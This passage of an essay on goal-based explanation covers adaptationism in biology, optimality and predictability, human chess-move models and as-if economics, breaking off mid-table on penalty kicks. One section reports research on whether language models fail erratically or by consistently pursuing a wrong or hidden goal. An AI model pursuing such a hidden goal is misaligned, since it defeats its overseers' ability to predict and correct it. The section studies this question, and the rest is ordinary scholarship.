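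The essay also attacks the habit of proposing a new purpose for a trait whenever an old one fails. Some clams have shells that meet in a zigzag line. Biologists once thought the zigzag strengthened the shell, and later decided that it kept out large particles, like a sieve. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer explanation might be right. They objected that when one purpose failed, biologists looked for another and never asked whether the trait had a purpose at all. Some researchers assumed adaptation without proposing a new purpose. One team looked for a link between genetic variation and the stability of the environment in the deep sea, found none, and concluded that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.

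### Other ways to get a trait

Gould and Lewontin listed several alternatives. One is genetic drift, random change in how common a gene is. If a few animals colonize an island, all their descendants may end up with a gene simply because the founders happened to carry it. Drift also eliminates useful genes. A new mutation that gives its carriers a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of becoming established, so we can't assume a helpful mutation will spread as soon as it appears.

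A trait can also be a by-product of selection on something else. The ancestors of *Tyrannosaurus* had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. This could be true even if *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground, as suggested on a museum sign in Boston. In breeding experiments on mice, selecting for body size alone also changed brain size, roughly in proportion to body size raised to the power 0.35. Doubling body size therefore makes the brain about 27 percent bigger, and this increase can be explained without giving the extra brain a separate purpose.

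Inherited body plans and the way embryos develop limit what selection can produce. Humans are not ideally built for walking upright because much of our body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs. Early stages of development are especially hard to change because so much of later development depends on them.

An objective can't explain why a system has one of several equally good solutions rather than another. The aim of winning, for example, can't explain a choice between equally good chess moves. Land snails of the genus *Cerion* on windy, rocky coasts usually evolve white, thick, squat shells. They have at least two ways of becoming white, two of becoming thick and three of becoming squat, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains why the coastal shells are squat, but not why the combination differs from one island to another.

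An organism can fit its surroundings without any selection for its particular shape. Parts of a coral colony are genetically identical, yet they can grow into different shapes in different currents.

### Exaptation

The mosaics in the spandrels illustrate another alternative, in which an organism finds a use for something that was already there. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) pointed out that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection had built for their present role and for any feature that is useful now. They proposed keeping "adaptation" for the first meaning and using "exaptation" for features that are useful now but that selection did not build for their current role.

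An exaptation may have had an earlier purpose. Live Science's *Exaptation* gives the example of feathers, which first appeared on dinosaurs that could not fly. An exaptation may also have had no earlier purpose. Gould's later article *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* gives the example of the umbilicus, a hollow that forms as a snail's shell coils around its axis, where some snails brood their eggs.

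Some biologists think the term "exaptation" does more harm than good. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) discusses penguins, whose ancestors flew. Selection has since reshaped penguin wings for swimming, so they are adaptations as well as exaptations. This is a good objection to sorting whole organs into two classes, but we still need to ask about particular features. For example, penguins have wings because their ancestors flew, while swimming explains how those wings differ from a gull's.

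### What the defenders conceded

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983) that all scientists try another hypothesis when one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell, among other cues. The comparison is not quite fair, because everyone already knew that birds could navigate, whereas the clam's zigzag may have no purpose.

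Mayr also argued that biologists have to try selection first because, he thought, they can show that selection would favor a trait but can't prove that the trait arose by chance. This argument is weaker against by-product explanations, from which separate predictions follow, as the mice show. His other argument was that looking for functions leads to discoveries. William Harvey asked why veins have valves, which helped him discover the circulation of the blood. But Harvey worked two centuries before Darwin, so his success supports asking what a part does, not assuming that selection built it for that purpose.

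Mayr conceded that the attack on unsupported explanations was fully justified, that it would be absurd to look for a purpose in ever smaller parts, and that nearly all evolutionists had underestimated chance. He also accepted that mammal embryos still form gill arches because later development has come to depend on them.

In a 1978 review, Maynard Smith had already answered earlier articles by Lewontin. He disagreed with some of the criticisms but urged modelers to take them seriously, and he thought the most damaging one was that optimality models are hard to test. He did not think these models require nature to optimize, but he accepted that they would be useless if organisms were not well adapted.

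Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, parodied the essay's style and argued that its influence owed a lot to rhetoric. He argued that what the essay called stories were ordinary hypotheses, which take time to test. But he admitted that in the 1970s, researchers in sociobiology, the study of how social behavior evolves, had sometimes produced hypotheses faster than anyone could test them. He added that biologists now paid more attention to nonadaptive explanations, perhaps partly because of the essay. He also described the essay as part of an "attempted intellectual lynching" of sociobiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this account of the essay's origins as historically incorrect.

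Dennett conceded the least. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he wrote that adaptationist thinking "is not optional" in biology, and that features which looked like bad design had repeatedly turned out to be clever. He even disputed the church example. Builders can support a dome on arches in other ways, so they may have chosen this one because it left good surfaces for mosaics. If so, the dome explains why something had to fill the corners, and the mosaics help explain what shape it took. But much of Dennett's case would still hold even if most evolutionary change had nothing to do with adaptation, because he was mainly defending a claim about what selection explains, not how often it acts.

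### Three claims that people confuse

In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) distinguished three claims. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and constraints so few, that we can largely predict from selection alone how organisms evolve. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism holds that looking for adaptation is a good way to do research.

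None of these implies another. According to the neutral theory, most genetic variation at the molecular level is due to mutation and drift. This contradicts a sweeping version of empirical adaptationism, but Richard Dawkins could accept it because neutral changes play no direct part in explaining how eyes became able to see. George Williams relied heavily on selection, but called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when they have to. Looking for adaptation can be useful even when selection has not produced the optimum, because the mismatch may reveal a constraint, as it did with small dung flies.

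Each claim also needs a different kind of support. Empirical adaptationism is about what happened in evolution, so biologists can look for evidence. Godfrey-Smith thought explanatory adaptationism could not be tested in the same way, since it is partly a view about which questions matter. Motoo Kimura, who developed the neutral theory, did not think a true explanation was less valuable because it had nothing to do with adaptation. Biologists can defend methodological adaptationism by pointing to its track record, though past success may not continue.

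### Testing whether selection is enough

Orzack and Sober proposed a way to test a version of the empirical claim, which holds that selection suffices to explain most traits above the molecular level and that those traits are locally optimal, meaning the best of the variants available to the population. To test one trait, biologists build a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. If adding these would not significantly improve the predictions, selection is enough to explain the trait. The model's predictions must statistically match both the observed numbers and the behavior of individuals, as with the wasp broods discussed earlier.

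Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets with the right data. One concerned a digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female can dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug, and she makes about 12 such choices in her six-week life. In New Hampshire, the observed mix of digging and entering did not differ significantly from the model's prediction, and individual wasps did not differ significantly from one another. The same model failed in Michigan. The other set covered 12 strains of the wasp *Nasonia*. Most strains adjusted their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but not by the predicted amounts.

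They suggested collecting 40 or 50 such studies. If 45 out of 50 traits proved to be optimal, biologists could accept adaptationism.

In *Testing Adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher called both the hypothesis and the test seriously flawed. They objected, among other things, that a selection-only model would pass even if a drift-only model did just as well. Orzack and Sober's main statement of the test did not allow for such ties, though they had said elsewhere in their article that ties call for more data. Godfrey-Smith suggested that it would be fairer to compare models of similar complexity, where one might describe selection in detail and another drift or growth.

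More recent critics doubt that any such count could settle the dispute. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, imagines a population with three versions of a trait. Drift eliminates the best version by chance, and the second best then spreads because selection favors it over the third. Both processes help explain the outcome, but we have no sensible way to say which contributed more. Zhang also argues that nobody can draw a representative sample of traits, because it is unclear what the full list would contain. Orzack and Sober had already met this problem when they counted three related sex ratio behaviors in *Nasonia* as one trait and admitted that they had no general rule for counting.

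Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, argues that empirical and methodological adaptationism both depend on the explanatory kind. Selection may explain why a species has short legs rather than the longer legs that some of its members had, but not why it has short legs rather than a shape that its embryos could never produce. Anyone who says that selection explains the legs, without saying which comparison they mean, has decided that only the first comparison matters. This is a strong argument against a general verdict on the power of selection, but not against answers to the narrower question. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists seldom use an optimality model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. Usually they claim only that the model describes the part selection played.

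### Four checks, two stories

We can therefore judge a proposed purpose without deciding how powerful selection is in general. Four questions help:

1. Did the researchers choose the objective before they saw the data?
2. Does it predict new quantities, or at least new facts?
3. Did anyone test a rival explanation that doesn't involve selection for this purpose?
4. Would a by-product look the same?

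A prediction that tests a proposed purpose can be very simple. The philosopher Herbert Spencer once told Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints, that the ridges on our fingers must protect the openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges, so Spencer's explanation was wrong.

Baum and Donoghue proposed a ratio for comparing a purpose with its rivals, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*. The ratio is the probability that the trait would have evolved through selection for the proposed role, divided by the probability that it would have evolved without such selection. If the ratio is close to one, then however neatly the story fits, the trait is no evidence for the purpose.

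Many clams and other mollusks have slanting or V-shaped markings. Camouflage can't explain the colors of some clams, because they are hidden: the animals live buried or have a thick outer layer over the shell. But one species lives on the branches of small colonial animals, and its markings mimic its surroundings. They also vary much less between individuals than such markings usually do. We would expect selection for camouflage to reduce variation, but we wouldn't expect a mere by-product of shell growth to become more uniform just where it is useful.

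David Barash's 1976 study of mountain bluebirds does badly on these checks. Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and, less often, his own mate. In later trials, he attacked the dummy less and his mate hardly at all. Barash concluded that males guard against raising another male's young, and relax once the eggs are laid because it is too late for a rival to father them.

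As Gould and Lewontin tell it, Barash thought of a plausible story and stopped there. The males may simply have recognized the dummy from the first time. Both explanations predict fewer attacks, so the decline doesn't show which is right. Showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs are laid would distinguish them. He should attack it rarely if males guard against rivals, but often if the earlier males had merely got used to it.

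Another team repeated the study with some changes, using eastern bluebirds, and never saw a male attack his mate after approaching the dummy. This doesn't refute Barash, since the two species may differ. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarce for eastern bluebirds and common for Barash's species, which would make possessiveness riskier for male eastern bluebirds. Counting unpaired females would test this idea. But the team also wrote that any careful study would presumably be consistent with evolutionary theory, which led Gould and Lewontin to ask, "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study"?

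Fleas provide a better example, which Mayr recommended as a model. Their bristles and spines seem to suit the hair of the animals they live on. Biologists noticed this in some fleas and then checked others, so they had settled on the purpose before seeing the later cases. This explanation also led to successful predictions. According to Robert Traub, who reviewed the evidence in 1980, a specialist could glance at a new kind of flea and correctly describe some characteristics of its host.

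Unrelated fleas on the same kind of host often have similar bristles, which counts against common ancestry as the explanation. A by-product of the flea's own growth would also be unlikely to match another animal's hair. The evidence is weaker on quantities, since Traub's claim includes no error rate or predicted bristle length, whereas the digger wasp model predicted actual frequencies. A host's coat may also directly affect how a flea's bristles grow, as currents shape corals. Raising fleas from one host on another would show whether the difference is inherited.

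## Judging whether a system is close enough to its optimum

Even the right objective can predict a system's behavior badly. It predicts well only if the system is near its optimum and the optimum is sharp, meaning that options unlike the best one score clearly worse. A system far from its optimum often does something other than what would best meet the objective. If the optimum is flat, many options are about equally good, and we can't predict from the objective which of them the system will choose.

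### Ten options

Suppose a system has ten options and we have no idea which it will take. Our uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If one option is clearly best and the system always takes it, knowing the goal removes all 3.3 bits. But if five options are tied for best, a perfect system could take any of them. That leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so knowing the goal removes only 1 bit.

The table adds two systems that make mistakes, and assumes that the mistakes fall evenly on the poor options.

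| Good options out of ten | How often the system picks a good one | Uncertainty the goal removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 3.3 bits |
| 1 | 80% of the time | 2.0 bits |
| 5 | Always | 1.0 bit |
| 5 | 90% of the time | 0.5 bits |

A system that picks the single best option four times in five is easier to predict than a perfect system choosing among five equally good options. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties make prediction almost as hard. A dung fly, for example, loses very little by ending mating a few minutes early.

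### An ant on a beach

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave an early version of this idea in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant crossing a beach leaves a winding path that is hard to describe. Simon argued that most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. The ant is heading home and going around obstacles, so someone with a map of the pebbles could predict much of the path while knowing little about ants.

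Simon added that a system's inner structure shows when the system is pushed to its limits. Under ordinary traffic, a bridge is a level surface to drive on, and only an overload reveals what it is made of. Ring attacks pushed KataGo past its limits in the same way. In familiar conditions, a system's goal is more likely to be enough to explain its behavior, and Herre's fig wasps fit the theory best in the conditions they met most often.

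David Marr, who studied vision, separated three levels of explanation in a 1982 book. His simplest example was a cash register. At the top level, we say that it adds, and that addition is the right operation because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods and buying nothing should cost nothing. The middle level is the procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the wheels or circuits. We can predict the total on the receipt from the top level as long as the machine works, but we need the lower levels to explain a jammed wheel.

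In the same year, Allen Newell, who had worked with Simon on early AI programs, proposed a "knowledge level" at which we predict an agent's behavior from its goals and knowledge. His rule was that an agent will select any action it knows will lead to one of its goals. When several actions do, the rule selects all of them, so we can't use it to predict which one the agent will perform, as with the five good options. Newell accepted that this level is incomplete and that some behavior can only be described at a lower one.

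The psychologist John Anderson turned the idea into a research method called rational analysis in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). It follows nearly the same steps as building an optimality model in biology, but the researcher also tries to assume as little as possible about the mind's limits. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied the method to forgetting. They found that the longer a word had been absent from New York Times headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and that this decline had much the same shape as the curve for human forgetting. A memory that makes recently used facts easiest to recall therefore suits a world in which those facts are the most likely to be needed.

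### Bayesian just-so stories

Many later rational analyses assume that people reason by Bayes' rule. The modeler has to choose a prior (what people believe beforehand), a likelihood (how strongly they think the evidence supports each answer) and a utility function (what they gain or lose by each answer). In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis objected that modelers can adjust all three in many arbitrary ways until the model fits the data, which makes the claim of near-optimality unfalsifiable. They also argued that these models rarely predict data better than other theories do.

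It is easy to make a wrong answer look optimal by adjusting the beliefs we attribute to people. For example, one urn holds 70 percent red balls and another holds 30 percent. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws three red balls from it, replacing the ball each time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the mostly red urn is 93 percent. Suppose people say 78 percent, which would be typical, since people in such experiments usually revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. We could call this a mistake. We could also call it optimal for people who believe the urns are 60 percent and 40 percent red, which gives 77 percent, or for people who started out giving the mostly red urn only a 22 percent chance, which gives 78 percent.

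These repairs won't fit new data equally well, because they predict different answers. After six red balls, people who misjudge the urns should say 92 percent, and people with the odd starting belief should say 98 percent. So an adjustable model can still fail a test, as long as the modeler sets the adjustments using one set of answers and tests them on another.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, took the reply to mean that researchers rarely claim people are near-optimal and mostly use the models as statistical tools for giving teleological explanations. This use is reasonable because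 an optimum can serve as a benchmark even for people who fall well short of it. But researchers can't use the benchmark to predict what people will do until they measure the size of the shortfall.

*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues from a series of case studies that researchers have been selective about the tasks and models they report. If they mostly publish results from tasks on which people do well, people will look closer to optimal than they are.

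### Estimating how near the optimum a system is

Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, made nearness to the optimum something to estimate from data instead of something to assume. Suppose that a neuron's behavior depends on a few settings, written together as θ. A theory of what the neuron is for gives each combination of settings a utility, U(θ). Młynarski and colleagues then give each combination a probability that rises with its utility:

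P(θ) = exp(β U(θ)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As in MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness scores, β = 0 means random choice and higher values favor the best options, but here the options are settings instead of actions. The researchers look for the β that makes the recorded data most probable.

Because β depends on the units of utility, they convert it to a scale from 0 to 1:

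nearness = (average utility at β − average utility at β = 0) / (highest utility − average utility at β = 0)

A score of 0 means the system does no better than random settings, and 1 means it is optimal. Suppose that, among the ten options, good ones have a utility of 1 and poor ones 0. The system that picks the single best option 80 percent of the time scores (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.78. The system that picks one of five good options 90 percent of the time scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The two are about equally close to their optimum, but knowing the goal removes nearly four times as much uncertainty about the first system's choice as about the second's.

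Młynarski and colleagues tested the method on simulated neurons, where they knew the right answer. Each neuron either fires or stays silent, and its job is to signal whether a predator, a prey animal or a mate is present. Its two settings are the position and steepness of its response curve. Four combinations of these settings tie for best, and broad ridges of good combinations surround them. With 20 responses per neuron, the method detected optimization in the best of three example neurons but not in the other two.

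They also simulated populations of 64 neurons. For one with a true β of 12, the method estimated 12.8. Even this strongly optimized population could in effect use about 30 percent of the possible combinations. In another population, the neurons were all very similar but their settings were not especially good for the job, and the method estimated a β of zero. Similarity among neurons is therefore not evidence of optimization for the goal being tested, though such neurons could be optimized for another goal.

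With enough data, the test can detect an advantage too small to matter, so Młynarski and colleagues also estimate how large the advantage is. The score's zero point depends on which options we count as possible. If we added ten useless options to the case with five good ones, the score would rise from 0.8 to 0.87 without any change in what the system does.

### Eyes near the limits of physics

For some biological systems, physics sets the best possible performance. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, Bialek (2026) holds that anyone who says an organism maximizes some quantity should be able to measure that quantity and compare it with the theoretical maximum.

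The biologist Horace Barlow did a calculation of this kind for insect eyes in 1952. An insect's eye has many small lenses, each supplying one pixel. On a head of radius R, lenses of width d give pixels with an angular size of about d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer picture. But light of wavelength λ spreads out as it passes through a lens, blurring the picture by about λ/d, so lenses can also be too small. The best compromise is roughly where the two are equal:

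d = √(λR)

An insect with a head four times as wide should have lenses twice as wide. Barlow measured museum specimens and found that lens size grows with the square root of head size. Richard Feynman later found that the formula matched one species of bee to within about 10 percent. The formula should fail for insects that fly at dusk, which need bigger lenses to collect more light, and Bialek reports that the exceptions are broadly as expected.

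Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck measured performance more directly, in a neuron that signals motion to a fly's brain. They showed the fly sudden movements of 0.12 or 0.24 degrees, which differ by about a tenth of the spacing between the eye's receptors. An observer could correctly identify the movement about 75 percent of the time from a single interval between two of the neuron's spikes. For about the first 30 milliseconds, the neuron was within a factor of two of the best possible performance, calculated from the measured noise in the receptors. A factor of two is impressive for a brain but would be a poor result for a model of mating times.

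Very different designs can also perform well. Ins ​ect eyes have receptors in a regular lattice, while the receptors in a human retina are arranged irregularly. Bialek and collaborators calculated how much information about a scene 1,141 receptors would capture in different arrangements. The regular lattice was always best, but scattering the receptors at random reduced the information captured by only a few percent over a wide range of conditions. We can therefore predict very little about where a given receptor will be from the goal of capturing information. On Młynarski and colleagues' scale, a typical random arrangement would score about zero, although it captures nearly as much information as the best one. Bialek argues that we can predict much from assuming a quantity is maximized only if the problem is hard enough that random designs do badly.

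Close to an optimum, moving a distance x in one direction lowers performance by about ½hx², where h measures how sharp the optimum is in that direction. If we allow a loss of 0.01, x can be at most 0.014 when h is 100, but 1.4 when h is 0.01. In systems from fly embryos to artificial neural networks, Bialek and collaborators found many directions in which large changes hardly matter. If they are right, big differences between individuals don't show that a species is far from its optimum. The pattern was missing, however, from a network that they trained on images with random labels.

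### Predicting human chess moves

Human chess players want to win but are much further from the best play than engines are. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared two ways of predicting human moves. One used the move that a strong engine, Stockfish or Leela, would play. The other used Maia, a set of neural networks trained on Lichess games to predict the move a person would choose. Each Maia network learned from the games of players at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900, and didn't search ahead.

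At best, Maia matched slightly over 52 percent of the players' moves, while Stockfish and Leela, including weakened versions, matched at most about 46 percent. Guessing at random among 35 legal moves would match about 3 percent. So even though the players were far from optimal, engines that look for good moves predicted a large share of their moves. Some of those moves were easy to predict, such as obvious recaptures.

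Maia's lead over Leela was about the same for obvious and non-obvious moves. Maia was also better at predicting blunders, which suggests that players of similar strength tend to make similar mistakes. Weakening an engine doesn't reproduce them, because a weak engine and a weak human make mistakes in different positions.

Newer models predict human moves better than Maia does. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's separate networks with one that covers all skill levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also predicts how long players think and when they resign. Allie beat a baseline that used whichever Maia network was closest to each player's rating. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 percent improvement over Maia from a method meant to represent how players think.

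None of these results suggests that the players had a goal other than winning. Maia predicts typical errors that can't be predicted from that goal alone, but it learned them from games played under the usual rules. If stalemate started counting as a win, anyone who knew that people play to win could predict that they would aim for it. A network trained on the old games would still predict that players who are ahead would avoid it.

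### Consistent and inconsistent errors in AI models

When a system misses its optimum, it helps to know whether it misses in the same way each time. A different goal or a false belief, for example, may explain a consistent error. If the errors change from one attempt to the next, no fixed goal will predict them well.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this in language models by giving each model the same task at least 30 times. They split its error into two parts:

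error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The "error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

In the coding tasks, a program scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. Suppose a model's programs pass a test in 80 percent of attempts. The error is 0.2. The average score is 0.2 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. For a single test, the measure always equals the pass rate (unless the model never fails), so a model whose pass rate rises from 50 to 90 percent becomes *more* incoherent by this definition. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the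 errors.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because such tasks also tend to be harder, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. They call the effect of task length their most robust finding.

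Model size had no such consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than it reduced variance.

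Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Tests with o4-mini confirmed this for groups of up to 32 answers. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 80 to 20 percent. But an agent often can't average its actions, because some of them, such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

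Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail erratically, as in industrial accidents, than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that their measure of incoherence ignores how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it rarely fails. RobertM also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability rather than a different goal, as it did in the small networks. KataGo's misjudgment of rings is a similar case.

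In a reply to RobertM's essay, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They defended their main argument, that a model with mostly inconsistent errors is less likely to pursue a wrong goal across many attempts, but said that training a model on a badly chosen objective could still produce consistent failures. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the results provide little evidence about hidden goals.

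The effect of length could instead come from the questions and not from the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the effect but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

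A model can also vary its answers without being confused. Someone who likes two restaurants equally may recommend either. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) therefore counts answers as incoherent only if no single agent could sincerely give them all. It finds that incoherence is especially obvious in models given extra training on narrow tasks, and that some of the incoherence others have reported in standard models may be ambiguity or indifference. This objection is weaker for science questions with one right answer, particularly since Hägele and colleagues let the models give probabilities for each choice. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, but a model with stable preferences can still make erratic mistakes in a long calculation.

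More recent tests of AI agents also found a lot of variation between attempts. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range coding agent, GLM-5.1, five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its error-incoherence can't be calculated from these counts alone. It would be 0.61 if the agent failed each mixed scenario once in five attempts, but only 0.19 if it failed each of them four times.

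In an office task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its attempts. Judged by Qwen's worst attempt alone, the two models would seem to have failed in the same way. Doubao's result is easier to predict, but it doesn't show that Doubao was pursuing a different goal, because the same obstacle may have stopped it each time. Removing the suspected obstacle and running the task again would help show which explanation is right.

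## Explaining market outcomes by incentives

Economists explain many market outcomes by assuming that firms seek the highest profit and consumers choose what suits them best. Most people fall well short of the best decision, and many business owners couldn't say what their best decision would have been. The explanation can still work if competition pushes the market toward the result that perfect calculation would have produced. Economists call this an as-if explanation because it treats a system as maximizing something without claiming that any part of it does the calculation.

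### Lucky travelers and expert billiard players

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked how much economists could predict without assuming that people have any foresight. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one road. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving after the others run out of fuel. If the stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be there instead, even though no driver has changed route.

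Firms need profit to survive, just as the travelers need gasoline to keep going. Suppose wages rise, and every business owner tells an interviewer that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labor per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average surviving firm uses less labor than before. The economist's prediction that higher wages lead to less use of labor is therefore correct for the industry, even though no owner decided to cut his workforce.

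But a firm needs only a profit to survive, not the highest possible profit. A firm that makes $1 million a year when it could have made $10 million will survive if its rivals do no better. So firms are selected for staying profitable against the competitors who actually exist. Alchian therefore expected economists to be better at predicting which way an industry would move than at predicting that it would reach the optimum. Firms that learn by trial and error may also get stuck short of the optimum. Alchian compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper that can climb to the top of one rock but may never find the top of the whole mound.

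Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and an observer who met only the leaders might think they had a method for winning.

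Milton Friedman argued more boldly in a 1953 essay that firms behave as if they maximized their expected returns, and that economists should judge this assumption by its predictions, not by whether it describes how managers think. Similarly, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the geometry and physics and calculates the best angle, although he doesn't actually do this. If he couldn't get much the same results some other way, he wouldn't be an expert. The leaves on a tree also grow as if each one sought as much sunlight as its neighbors allowed, because leaves grow better where there is more sun. Part of Friedman's evidence about firms was that those that stray too far from maximizing returns tend to lose money and shrink.

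Alchian thought selection made the assumption of maximization unnecessary, whereas Friedman used selection to defend that assumption. Both evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of maximization now claim Alchian's paper as support for their views, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of his early work.

The billiard player is also a favorable example for the as-if assumption because he has taken thousands of similar shots and seen the result of each within seconds. A baker who adjusts the number of loaves every morning is in a similar position. The assumption is less safe for a company deciding whether to buy its largest competitor, since the company may face that choice only once.

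### Objections to judging only the predictions

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) attacked Friedman's argument that economists could test the assumption of maximization only through its predictions about markets. Simon replied that this would be true if nobody could observe people making decisions, "but we do have microscopes." Researchers can watch managers decide, second by second if necessary, and what they see can contradict the assumption as clearly as market data can.

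Friedman had also compared the assumption to the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. The law works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Simon pointed out that it works for the ball because air makes little difference to its fall. So the example shows that we need to know when an assumption's error is small, not that a wildly wrong assumption can still predict well.

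Simon's most damaging point was that market data are often consistent with both maximizing and cruder behavior. Top executives' pay, for example, rises with company size. Economists could derive this from profit maximization only by adding special assumptions about how managerial ability is distributed. Simon assumed only that, by custom, managers earn a fixed multiple of their immediate subordinates' pay. Suppose each manager supervises five people and earns 1.5 times as much as they do. A company five times as large has one more layer of management, so its top executive earns 1.5 times as much as the smaller company's. Simon accepted that the standard theory might handle stable markets close to a competitive equilibrium, but he thought it did badly where the future is uncertain or where a few firms try to outguess one another.

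Behavioral economists often try to make the assumptions more realistic by adding psychological terms to what people are supposed to maximize. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, object that the result is still an as-if model and requires an even harder calculation. The added terms also make the model easier to fit to almost anything, which was also the problem with the purposes that biologists invented after the fact.

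One of their examples is cumulative prospect theory, which has five adjustable numbers describing how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. When these numbers were chosen to fit the data, the theory matched the majority's choice in 99 of 100 pairs of gambles. When they were fixed in advance from an earlier study, it predicted only 75 percent of the majority choices. A simple rule with no adjustable numbers, which compares one feature of the gambles at a time, predicted 85 percent. Gigerenzer helped develop the simple rule, so others should repeat the comparison on new gambles. But the drop from 99 to 75 percent is a problem by Friedman's standard, because he judged theories by their predictions.

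### Where to aim a penalty kick

Assuming that people maximize sometimes gives an exact number that researchers can check. When several people each pursue their own goal, the prediction is usually an equilibrium. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) tested an equilibrium prediction on 1,417 penalty kicks taken in professional soccer between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England.

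The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side without waiting to see where the ball is going. Each kicker has a strong side, toward which he kicks more naturally, and a weak side. (Palacios-Huerta labels the weak side "left", whichever foot the player uses, and counts the few kicks down the middle with the strong side.) The kicker's chance of scoring depends on both choices:

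| | Keeper goes to the kicker's weak side | Keeper goes to the kicker's strong side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weak side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the strong side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

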